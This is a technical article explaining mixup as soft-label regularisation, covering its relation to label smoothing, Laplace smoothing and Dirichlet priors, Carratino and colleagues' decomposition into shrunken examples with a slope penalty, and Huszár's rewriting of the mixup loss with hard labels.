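# Mixup as soft-label regularisation, and its Bayesian and Laplace-smoothing interpretations

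## Mixup, label smoothing and Laplace smoothing defined

Mixup is a technique for training classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as photographs or sound clips into a fixed set of classes. It takes a weighted average of two randomly paired training examples, pixel by pixel in the case of photographs, and averages their labels with the same weights. This takes a few lines of code. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *mixup* and found that it lowered the error of most of the networks they tried.

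Why mixup helps is less obvious, but one explanation is mainly about the labels. An averaged label no longer puts all its weight on one class, so mixup resembles an older technique, label smoothing. Label smoothing in turn resembles a correction to counts that goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century and has a Bayesian derivation. The exact definitions determine how far these resemblances hold.

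### Hard labels, logits and cross-entropy

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K unbounded scores z₁, …, z_K, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Only the gaps between logits matter here, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every p_k unchanged. The label is a distribution over the classes too. A hard label puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on the rest, while a soft label spreads the probability over several. Training compares the prediction p with the label q by means of the cross-entropy,

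H(q, p) = −(q₁ ln p₁ + … + q_K ln p_K),

and adjusts the classifier so that the average over the training set falls. With hard labels and the original examples this is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation in the literature. The sum then shrinks to a single term, −ln p_y, where y is the correct class.

The discussion below relies mainly on two properties of cross-entropy. First, it is linear in the label, so the loss on an average of two labels equals the average of the two losses. Second, its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − q_k, so on any one input the loss is lowest exactly where the prediction equals the label.

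A prediction can never equal a hard label, because softmax gives every class some probability as long as the logits are finite. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, pointed out that the loss therefore approaches its lower limit only as the correct logit becomes much larger than all the others. Suppose there are ten classes, the nine wrong logits are equal, and the correct one exceeds them by a gap g. The loss is then ln(1 + 9e^(−g)), which keeps falling as g grows, but by smaller and smaller amounts. It is about 0.095 at a gap of 4.5 and 0.0004 at a gap of 10.

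The same thing happens for a whole training set if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector puts every example on its correct side. Doubling such a vector doubles every margin and lowers the loss, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, gave a short proof that the weights grow without limit. With two classes, we can flip the sign of the inputs in one of them, so that "correct" means w·x > 0 for every example. If w* is a separating vector, its inner product with the gradient of the loss is a sum of negative terms, because the loss always decreases as the margin grows and w*·x is always positive. So the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. Gradient descent therefore sends the weights to infinity, but slowly. After t steps, they have grown like log t and the loss has fallen like 1/t. Their direction converges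 to the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples.

The theorem is mainly about linear classifiers, but much the same applies to the last layer of a deep network that gets every training example right, since doubling that layer's weights and biases doubles every logit gap.

Szegedy and colleagues saw two problems in this. A model that learns to give full probability to every training label is not guaranteed to generalise. Because the gradient never exceeds 1 in size, a model with very large gaps is also slow to adapt.

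### Mixup

Mixup takes two training examples at random, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), draws a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ with the label ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Suppose the first example is a photograph of a cat, the second is a photograph of a dog, and λ = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture gets brightness 170. The label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The loss is linear in the label, so it equals 0.7 times the loss for "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for "dog". It is lowest when the model predicts those same proportions, which puts the cat logit ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 above the dog logit. Every other class keeps a target of 0. If both photographs show cats, the label stays hard.

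The mixing weight λ usually comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1). The density is symmetric around one half for every α, so neither example is favoured. The value of α controls how thoroughly the examples are mixed. At α = 1, every λ is equally likely. Below 1, the density is U-shaped, and most draws leave one of the two examples nearly intact. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of draws give one example a share of at least 0.9, compared with one fifth at α = 1. Above 1, the density peaks at one half. As α goes to 0, mixup reduces to ordinary training, and as α goes to infinity, the model trains only on midpoints between examples.

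Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved on ordinary training, and large values led to underfitting. They also found that blending three or more examples at once brought no further gain, and that blending only within a class did not match the gains of blending across classes.

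Descriptions of mixup differ on how to choose the second example. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty methods for neural networks, describes it as a neighbour of the first. In the original method, it can be any training example, and this choice worked better in the original ablations.

Zhang and colleagues presented mixup as a case of vicinal risk minimisation. Ordinary training treats the data as a set of isolated points and averages the loss over them. In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, proposed to replace each point by a small cloud of points around it, its vicinity, and to average the loss over the clouds:

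R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x)

Here ℓ is the loss, Pᵢ is the cloud around xᵢ, and every point in the cloud keeps the label yᵢ.

Training on a neighbourhood can amount to adding a penalty, as one of their examples shows. Let f be linear, f(x) = w·x + b, let the loss be the squared error, and let each cloud be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A point in the cloud is xᵢ + e, where e is noise with mean zero. Averaging the squared error (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ + w·e)² over the noise removes the cross term and leaves (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + σ²‖w‖². The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty on large weights. Minimising their sum is ridge regression, a standard method since 1970.

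Mixup extends the vicinity of each training example along straight lines towards every other training example, including those of other classes, and changes the label along each line. Chapelle and colleagues kept the label fixed, as do the flips and small rotations of common image augmentation.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing leaves the inputs alone. It came out of the same 2015 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, as one of several changes to an image classifier. They replaced the hard label q by

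q′ = (1 − ε)q + εu,

where u is a fixed distribution over the classes and ε a small number. They suggested the prior distribution of the labels for u, and in their experiments used the uniform one, u_k = 1/K. One can picture the procedure as a lottery: with probability ε, throw the true label away and draw a new one from u. Since cross-entropy is linear in the label, training on q′ gives the average result of that lottery.

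With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the nine others 0.01. Now a finite optimum exists. The loss is lowest where p = q′, so the ratio of the correct probability to any wrong one should be 91, and the logit gap should be ln 91 ≈ 4.5. With the nine wrong logits equal again, the loss at gap g is ln(1 + 9e^(−g)) + 0.09g. The added term grows with the gap and ends the race:

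| Logit gap | Probability of the correct class | Loss, hard label | Loss, smoothed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.095 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.900 |
| 20 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | 1.800 |

In general the best gap is ln(1 + K(1 − ε)/ε), which is about 9.1 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the same ε. Szegedy and colleagues reported that label smoothing reduced error on ImageNet by about 0.2 percentage points. This improvement was modest, but consistent enough that many later image classifiers adopted the method.

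They also split the loss in two, again by linearity: H(q′, p) = (1 − ε)H(q, p) + εH(u, p). The first part is the ordinary loss, slightly scaled down. The second pulls every prediction towards u.

Early attempts to explain the benefit started from this second part. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) described overconfidence as low entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. They penalised low-entropy predictions directly and showed that this penalty is closely related to label smoothing. Both methods penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction p and the uniform distribution u, a measure of distance that depends on which distribution comes first. Label smoothing uses KL(u‖p) and the confidence penalty uses KL(p‖u). (Their printed formula for label smoothing has a minus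 sign before the divergence, which must be a slip, as it would reward distance from uniform.) The two methods performed similarly. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, a network with dropout had a test error of 7.04%, compared with 6.89% when label smoothing was added and 6.77% with the confidence penalty.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examines how label smoothing affects the second-to-last layer of a network. The logit of class k is the inner product h·w_k of that layer's activations h and a weight vector w_k, which acts as a template for the class. Since ‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·w_k + ‖w_k‖², and the last term is usually about the same for all classes, a high logit means that h lies close to the template. Smoothed labels are fitted best when the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by the same amount, so training on them pushes h towards the correct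 template and to equal distances from all the others. In the paper's plots, the examples of each class did gather in tight clusters.

Label smoothing with ε = 0.05 improved the calibration of a residual network on CIFAR-100, reducing its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.150 to 0.024. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and the ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Rescaling the logits of the ordinary network after training worked about as well, giving an ECE of 0.021.

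The tight clusters made distillation less effective. In distillation, a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", including the probabilities of wrong classes, which carry information about which classes resemble each other. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had 0.67% error and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) returned to the over-tight clusters and also examined a second defect, that label smoothing makes models overconfident on the examples they misclassify. Label smoothing therefore reduces overconfidence on average, but can fail to do so on misclassified examples, where the reduction is most wanted.

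### Additive smoothing and the Dirichlet prior

Laplace's problem was about counting. Someone has seen N observations, n_k of them in class k, and wants the probability that the next one will fall in class k. The raw frequency n_k/N gives probability zero to anything not yet seen, which is rash when N is small. Additive smoothing pretends that a extra observations of each class had come in beforehand:

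estimate for class k = (n_k + a) / (N + Ka)

The number a is the pseudo-count, and it need not be a whole number. Laplace used a = 1. In his sunrise example, a person who has watched for ten days and seen the sun rise every day should put the chance of another sunrise at 11/12.

The choice of a strongly affects the estimate when there are few observations and many classes. If three people each assign a photograph to one of ten classes and all choose "cat", the raw frequency for "cat" is 1. With a = 1, the estimate drops to 4/13, or 0.31. With a = 0.1, it is 3.1/4, or 0.78.

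The formula has an exact Bayesian derivation. A convenient prior for the unknown class probabilities π₁, …, π_K is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to π₁^(a−1) × … × π_K^(a−1). When a = 1, all possible sets of probabilities are equally plausible beforehand; a larger a favours even ones and a smaller a favours lopsided ones. Given the π's, the probability of the observed counts is proportional to π₁^(n₁) × … × π_K^(n_K). By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the product of these two expressions, so the exponents add up to n_k + a − 1. The posterior is therefore also a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters n_k + a. Its mean for π_k is the kth parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, or (n_k + a)/(N + Ka), which is also the probability that the next observation belongs to class k.

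In a paper on estimating probabilities from sparse counts, Griffiths and Tenenbaum list the traditional choices of a: Laplace's law uses a = 1, the Jeffreys–Perks law uses a = 0.5, and Lidstone's law uses an arbitrary a.

The posterior can also be summarised by its peak, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of its mean. The peak is at (n_k + a − 1)/(N + Ka − K) when a is above 1. Under a flat prior (a = 1), it is at the raw frequency, with no smoothing, and it matches Laplace's formula when a = 2. "The Bayesian estimate under a Dirichlet prior" is therefore ambiguous unless the summary, such as the mean or the peak, is specified.

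Additive smoothing is still used to turn real counts into soft labels. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), the counts are votes from several annotators on the same item, and the smoothed frequencies are the training targets. With three annotators per item, pseudo-counts of 0.5 and 1 hurt because they obscured what little signal the votes contained. With ten annotators, every pseudo-count tested helped.

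### The claims about mixup

The label-based account of mixup makes four claims.

Mixup smooths labels. Zhang and colleagues noted the similarity to label smoothing, but added that label smoothing softens the label independently of the input, while mixup ties the two together. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, derived label smoothing as one of several effects of the mixup loss. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes mixup as label smoothing that depends on the instance. *On Mixup Training* (2019) also attributes the better calibration of mixup models to soft labels, because putting probability on more than one class keeps the largest logit from growing too large.

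The smoothing discourages the model from relying on one strong feature. If every cat photograph in the training set has the same watermark, extra weight on the watermark always lowers the loss under hard labels. Soft labels set a finite target for the logit gap, so weight that pushes the gap past that target raises the loss. The model may then use ears and whiskers as well. *For Better or For Worse?* (2024) contains theorems on which features a model learns from softened labels, covering both label smoothing and mixup.

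In the Laplace-smoothing interpretation, a hard label is a count of one observation, and adding pseudo-counts and normalising gives the soft label.

The smoothing is Bayesian in the sense that the soft label encodes a prior belief about the class probabilities, which training combines with the data. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) proves that the training objective for plain label smoothing is equivalent to MAP estimation under a Dirichlet prior, assuming the prior is the same for every input. The claim about mixup extends this interpretation to labels that change with each pair of mixed examples.

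## How mixup pulls training labels towards the class frequencies

Carratino and colleagues rewrote the mixup loss exactly as the loss of ordinary training on altered examples with noise added, where the altered labels are smoothed labels. They then approximated the effect of the noise, which gives a penalty on the slope of the model. The penalty deserves less trust than the label smoothing because it depends on this approximation.

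### From mixed pairs to shrunken examples

The mixup loss is an average over all ordered pairs of training examples and over the mixing weight λ. Mixing a cat with a dog at λ = 0.3 gives the same picture and the same label as mixing the dog with the cat at λ = 0.7. Both orders occur equally often, and the Beta(α, α) density is symmetric, so we can always put the example with the larger share first. Let θ be that share, the larger of λ and 1−λ, which lies between 1/2 and 1. The loss becomes

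(1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ( f(θxᵢ + (1−θ)xⱼ), θyᵢ + (1−θ)yⱼ ) ],

where E averages over θ and over a random partner j. This now looks like an ordinary training loss. Each training example has one term, and the term averages over random versions of that example.

What does the average version look like? The share θ averages to θ̄, the partner's input averages to the data mean x̄, and the partner's label averages to the class frequencies ȳ. Since θ and j are independent, the averages are

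x′ᵢ = x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄)
y′ᵢ = ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ).

Input and label both move towards their means by the same fraction, 1−θ̄. The rest is noise with mean zero, δ in the input and η in the label:

δ = (θ − θ̄)(xᵢ − x̄) + (1 − θ)(xⱼ − x̄)
η = (θ − θ̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) + (1 − θ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

For any model and any loss ℓ, the mixup loss equals the average of ℓ(f(x′ᵢ + δ), y′ᵢ + η) (Theorem 1 of the paper). The first part of both δ and η comes from the varying share, and the second part comes from the random partner.

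The shrunken label can also be written as (1−ε)yᵢ + εȳ with ε = 1−θ̄, which is the formula for label smoothing with the class frequencies as the fixed distribution. Label smoothing usually uses a uniform distribution, which matches the class frequencies only when the classes are balanced. When they are unbalanced, the two methods can differ a good deal. Suppose the training set is 90% cats and 10% dogs, and ε = 0.25. Uniform smoothing gives every example a target of 0.875 for its own class. Mixup gives the cats 0.975 and the dogs only 0.775, so the rare class gets the softer labels.

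### How much smoothing a given α produces

The density of λ is λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1)/B(α, α), where the Beta function B(α, α) is the constant that makes it integrate to 1. The average of θ − 1/2 is therefore

(2/B(α, α)) ∫ (λ − 1/2) [λ(1−λ)]^(α−1) dλ, from 1/2 to 1.

The integrand is the derivative of −[λ(1−λ)]^α/(2α), which equals −4^(−α)/(2α) at λ = 1/2 and zero at λ = 1. So

θ̄ = 1/2 + 4^(−α)/(α B(α, α)).

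At α = 1, B = 1, θ̄ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25. The table gives other values for ten balanced classes. Its last column gives the logit gap at which a prediction matches the smoothed label.

| α | ε = 1−θ̄ | Target, correct class | Target, each wrong class | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.947 | 0.006 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.010 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.856 | 0.016 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.025 | 3.4 |
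| towards ∞ | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 2.4 |

The usual setting for label smoothing, ε = 0.1, corresponds to α ≈ 0.2, which is in the middle of the range that worked on ImageNet. The CIFAR experiments used α = 1, which corresponds to ε = 0.25, and ε never exceeds one half however large α becomes.

These targets are averages, and individual labels vary widely around them. With ten balanced classes and α = 1, one partner in ten belongs to the same class, so the label stays hard. In the other nine cases, the target for the main example's class is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The average target is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775.

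### What label smoothing lacks

Mixup pairs the soft label y′ᵢ with the shrunken input x′ᵢ, whereas label smoothing pairs its soft label with the original input. At α = 1, shrinking moves every pixel a quarter of the way towards its average over the training set, so a pixel with brightness 200 in a cat photograph and an average of 120 becomes 180. The target 0.775 applies to this lower-contrast picture, and the formula does not require the model to predict 0.775 for the original photograph.

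A sufficiently flexible model can still predict the original training examples with certainty. In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) derived the best possible prediction at each point separately and proved that, for any finite training set, the mixup optimum gives the correct class probability 1 at every original training example. Mixup sometimes pairs an example with itself, which puts a hard label exactly on the original point, while any other mixture has a vanishing chance of landing that close. A continuous function can achieve these predictions as long as no training example lies on a line between two others, at least one of which belongs to another class.

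They also tested what happens when an example does lie on such a line. Their data set had three points, 0, 1 and 2, with the middle one in a class of its own. Blends of the outer points often land near the middle one but carry the outer points' label. A small network trained with α = 1 still classified all three correctly, and gave the outer points probabilities of 0.995 and 0.979 for their class, compared with 0.92 in their smoothed label. At α = 32, where most blends are nearly even, the network gave the wrong class a probability of 0.603 at the middle point. Such collinearity appears to be rare among images. Even at α = 1024, a residual network's accuracy on the original training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came within one percentage point of ordinary training.

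Mixup also has correlated noise. Cross-entropy equals ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) minus the inner product of label and logits, so we can split off the label noise exactly:

E[ℓ(f(x′ᵢ + δ), y′ᵢ + η)] = E[ℓ(f(x′ᵢ + δ), y′ᵢ)] − E[η · f(x′ᵢ + δ)]

The first term on the right is label smoothing on noisy, shrunken inputs. If η were independent of δ, the second term would be zero, and the label noise would have no effect on the average loss. In mixup, however, δ and η come from the same share and partner. When the dog takes up more of the picture, it also takes up more of the label, and the second term lowers the loss when the logits follow these changes. According to Carratino and colleagues, this may be why Zhang and colleagues got better results from mixup than from mixed inputs with separately smoothed labels.

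Separating the labels into a smoothed label and noise is only one way to write the loss, which can also be written with hard labels throughout. The value ε = 1−θ̄ is specific to the smoothed-label form.

### The slope penalty

To see what the noise does to the model, Carratino and colleagues expanded the loss around each shrunken example to second order (their Theorem 2). Terms linear in the noise average out to zero. What remains depends on the noise only through its covariances. For the input noise, the covariance matrix is

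C = σ²(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ + γ²Σ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, σ² is the variance of θ and γ² is the average of (1−θ)². At α = 1 these are 1/48 and 1/12. The random partner therefore contributes noise with a standard deviation of about 29% of that of the data, in every direction.

The result is easiest to read with two classes. Let f now be a single logit and s = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) the predicted probability, and let v = s(1−s), the rate at which the probability changes with the logit. Leaving out a term in the curvature of f, the approximate loss for example i is

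ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), y′ᵢ) + ½v(∇f)ᵀC(∇f) − cᵀ∇f,

where ∇f is the slope of the logit with respect to the input and c the covariance between input noise and label noise. The quadratic term punishes steep slopes. The linear term rewards a slope in the direction in which the label changes. Completing the square combines them into

½v(∇f − J)ᵀC(∇f − J), with J = C⁻¹c/v,

minus a remainder that does not involve the slope. Here C⁻¹c is the least-squares slope for predicting the label noise from the input noise. Dividing by v converts it from probabilities into logits. So the penalty is smallest when the predicted probability changes, near x′ᵢ, as a linear regression of labels on inputs would have it change. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, has a similar penalty, but one that pulls the slope towards zero. The target J comes from the correlation of the two noises, and with independent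 noises it would be zero here too.

Label smoothing matters here because it keeps the factor v from getting close to zero. Under ordinary training, predictions on easy examples approach certainty. At a probability of 0.9999, v is about 0.0001, and the quadratic term almost disappears. With two balanced classes and α = 1, the smoothed target is 0.875, where v is 0.109, roughly a thousand times larger. Soft labels therefore keep the penalty on steep slopes active for examples that the model already classifies correctly. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this interaction may be why mixing the inputs alone works poorly. Only the quadratic term fades for confident predictions. The completed square does not, because J grows like 1/v, but the remainder that I left out of the formula above cancels this growth.

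Recent theory supports the claim that soft labels lead to unsaturated predictions, at least for linear classifiers. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) studied a family of penalties on the logits that includes label smoothing. Under these penalties, each example has a finite best logit, and training gathers the logits around it. For Gaussian data, they proved that the weights converge to the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, in which the scores vary least relative to their mean, rather than to the maximum-margin direction that ordinary training reaches. In their simulations, the strength of the penalty clearly affected the length of the weight vector but had much less effect on its direction.

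A flatter function also changes less when someone tampers with the input. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar expansion around the original examples. It proves that, for logistic regression with every training example correctly classified, the approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on the approximate loss under a small worst-case perturbation. *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2022) derives penalties on slope and curvature for a broader class of methods, including CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another.

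### How far to trust the second-order approximation

A second-order expansion is accurate for small noise, but the noise in mixup is often large. Lowering α shrinks the terms that the expansion omits, but no faster than the penalties it keeps, because the average of every power of 1−θ shrinks in proportion to α as α goes to 0. At small α, most examples are almost unmixed, but the few that do mix still mix thoroughly. The journal version by Carratino and colleagues states that the approximation converges to the exact loss as mixing fades. This is right for the total loss, but the paper gives the limit as α → ∞, while its own formulas require α → 0.

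The experimental evidence for the approximation is encouraging but narrow. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, and its training loss, test loss and accuracy closely followed those of real mixup. They had to drop the curvature term because it made training numerically unstable, so the experiment tests the slope penalty without it. They also measured the penalties in networks trained in other ways. Mixup networks had the smallest penalties but not the smallest loss on the shrunken examples, as expected if mixup trades one against the other. The check in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* used only two-moons, a toy data set of two interlocking crescents.

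In *MixupE*, Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022) were more sceptical of stopping at second order. They showed that mixup acts on directional derivatives of all orders, and that making the remainder small requires many of them. Their expansion around the original examples has a first-order term whose coefficients can be negative. For two residual networks on CIFAR-10, they found negative values early in training, when mixup was therefore rewarding steeper slopes for some examples. This is compatible with the slope penalty above, since its target J is generally not zero and a function that starts out nearly flat has to become steeper to reach it. But "mixup penalises slopes" is too simple a description. Adding an explicit penalty on the absolute value of the first-order term raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 percentage points over plain mixup.

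The approximation is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, but I would not use it to predict its size in a large network.

### Entropy, and what happens in linear models

Smoothed labels should make predictions less certain, and for one kind of model Carratino and colleagues proved that they do. Their Proposition 1 compares two linear classifiers with logits Wx, both trained with cross-entropy on the original inputs, one with hard labels and the other with the smoothed labels y′ᵢ. It gives a lower bound:

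average entropy with smoothed labels ≥ θ̄ × (average entropy with hard labels) + (1−θ̄) × (entropy of ȳ)

The proof uses the known result that, at the optimum of these models, the prediction errors multiplied by the inputs sum to zero over the training set. Many sets of predictions satisfy this condition, and the trained model's predictions are the ones with the highest average entropy. Mixing each hard-label prediction with ȳ, in proportions θ̄ and 1−θ̄, gives predictions that satisfy the condition for the smoothed labels, so their average entropy cannot exceed that of the smoothed-label model. Because entropy is concave, their average entropy is also at least the same weighted average of the hard-label model's average entropy and the entropy of ȳ. That weighted average is therefore a lower bound on the smoothed-label model's average entropy.

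With ten balanced classes and α = 1, the second term alone is 0.25 × ln 10 ≈ 0.58, about the entropy of a prediction that gives one class probability 0.89 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The bound guarantees an increase whenever the hard-label predictions have a lower average entropy than ȳ, which always holds if the model has an intercept.

The proposition covers label smoothing in linear models, without shrunken inputs or noise, so it does not prove that mixup raises entropy in a deep network. The only evidence for that is experimental. LeNet's predictions on CIFAR-10 test images were very confident after ordinary training, less confident after label smoothing, and least confident after mixup.

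In linear least-squares regression, mixup changes nothing at all. If r₁ and r₂ are the errors of a linear function on two examples, its error on their mixture is λr₁ + (1−λ)r₂. Squaring this and averaging over all pairs at α = 1 gives

⅔ × (mean of r²) + ⅓ × (mean of r)².

Ordinary least squares with an intercept minimises the first mean and makes the second zero, so it also minimises the weighted sum. Other values of α change only the two weights, so the solution stays the same. The labels shrink towards their mean, as they do in classification, but the inputs shrink towards theirs by the same factor, so a straight line through the means keeps its slope.

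With a ridge penalty, mixup does change the linear fit. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) shows that adding mixed examples shrinks the data relative to the penalty. In the formula above, with centred data, the factor ⅔ makes the same penalty effectively 1.5 times as strong. For linear classifiers on high-dimensional Gaussian inputs, Chidambaram and colleagues proved that mixup and ordinary training lead to the same classifier with high probability.

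### Rescaling at test time

If mixup trains a model on shrunken inputs and shrunken labels, then perhaps one should shrink the test inputs too and stretch the outputs back. Carratino and colleagues proposed to replace the prediction f(x) by

ȳ + (f(x̄ + θ̄(x − x̄)) − ȳ)/θ̄,

which takes a few lines of code and no retraining. For regression this inverts the shrinkage exactly. For classification they applied it to the logits, although the shrinkage acts on probabilities, so there it is closer to a heuristic. With balanced classes, the output step amounts to dividing all logits by θ̄. At α = 1 that would turn a probability of 0.775 into about 0.92, where a true inverse would give 1.

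On the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, rescaling generally raised accuracy and lowered the loss and calibration error. It always made the results worse for networks trained without mixup, which suggests that it corrects something specific to mixup. The results for a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet are more mixed. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set, ImageNet-A contains images chosen for their difficulty, and ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur.

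| Test images | α | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, rescaled | ECE, plain | ECE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 77.7% | 77.8% | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.25 | 65.4% | 65.6% | 0.034 | 0.075 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.5 | 65.8% | 65.9% | 0.042 | 0.072 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.25 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.363 | 0.432 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.316 | 0.432 |
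| ImageNet-C | 0.25 | 46.6% | 46.4% | 0.065 | 0.104 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.5 | 47.6% | 47.2% | 0.079 | 0.110 |

The gains in accuracy were small. At α = 0.25, the gain on the standard test set was 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.2. The only large improvement was in calibration at α = 0.5, where the error fell from 0.071 to 0.028. In every other row calibration got worse, and on the corrupted images accuracy fell as well.

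The corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 19 types of corruption at five intensities each, show the same pattern in more detail. Rescaling helped on a few measures at low intensity, but plain mixup's advantage grew as the corruption became stronger. This is probably because rescaling sharpens the predictions, which helps if mixup has left a network underconfident, but networks tend to be overconfident already on corrupted images. Whether mixup leaves a network underconfident depends on α and the data. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) notes, after citing the label-smoothing account, that mixup does not necessarily improve calibration.

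## Writing the mixup loss without mixed labels

In the blog post *mixup: Data-Dependent Data Augmentation*, Ferenc Huszár (2017) showed that the mixup loss can also be written exactly without mixed labels. One blends two inputs and keeps only the hard label of the first, provided that the first input's weight is drawn from a lopsided distribution, Beta(α+1, α). Every model then has the same expected loss as under mixup, which makes it less clear in what sense mixup smooths labels.

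### Huszár's derivation

Let ℓ(x, y) be the cross-entropy between a label y and the model's prediction at input x, and let x̃ = λx₁ + (1−λ)x₂ be a blend. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so

ℓ(x̃, λy₁ + (1−λ)y₂) = λℓ(x̃, y₁) + (1−λ)ℓ(x̃, y₂).

The right-hand side is the average loss when we flip a coin that lands heads with probability λ, then use the hard label y₁ on heads and y₂ on tails. This average equals the mixup loss.

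So far, λ comes first and the coin second. Bayes' rule lets us reverse the order. Since λ averages one half, the coin shows heads half the time. Given heads, the density of λ is proportional to its original density times the probability of heads:

λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1) × λ = λ^α(1−λ)^(α−1),

which is the density of Beta(α+1, α), the posterior that a Beta(α, α) prior gives after one observation. Given tails, λ follows Beta(α, α+1), so the share of the second example, 1−λ, follows Beta(α+1, α).

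Either way, the example that supplies the label has a share drawn from Beta(α+1, α), and the other example is a random partner. Heads and tails differ only in which of the two we called the first, and random pairing treats them alike. Therefore

mixup loss = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(λxᵢ + (1−λ)xⱼ, yᵢ) ], with λ from Beta(α+1, α).

The labelled example's share averages (α+1)/(2α+1), which is 2/3 at α = 1 and 0.86 at α = 0.2.

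Huszár's formulas use Beta(α, α+1) instead of Beta(α+1, α), which would put most blends close to the example whose label he ignores. This must be a slip, because his code uses the correct order and his remark that about 80% of draws exceed 0.9 at α = 0.1 is correct only for Beta(1.1, 0.1).

We can check this with a blend of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. At α = 1, the density of Beta(2, 1) is 2λ. The blend gets the label "cat" when λ = 0.7, where the density is 1.4, and the label "dog" when λ = 0.3, where the density is 0.6. It is therefore labelled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, which matches the mixed label. The blend is also as frequent as in ordinary mixup, which produces it in two orders with density 1 each, because both totals are 2. For other values of α the densities change, but their ratio is always λ to 1−λ.

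The argument works for any loss whose model-dependent part is linear in the label. Squared error is one example, because averaging the squared errors for y₁ and y₂ with weights λ and 1−λ gives the squared error for the mixed label plus λ(1−λ)(y₁−y₂)², which does not depend on the model. Linear regression on centred data confirms the result. At α = 1, mixing the inputs but not the labels multiplies the covariance of input and label by the average of λ, which is 2/3. It multiplies the input variance by the average of λ² + (1−λ)², which is 1/2 + 1/6, also 2/3. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so it does not change, which agrees with the earlier result that mixup leaves linear least squares unchanged.

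Zhang and colleagues distinguished mixup from ordinary data augmentation, which keeps the label fixed. In Huszár's form, mixup also keeps the label fixed. The relation between classes comes from overlap, because the blends around a cat image and those around a dog image cover the same segment between the two images but have different labels.

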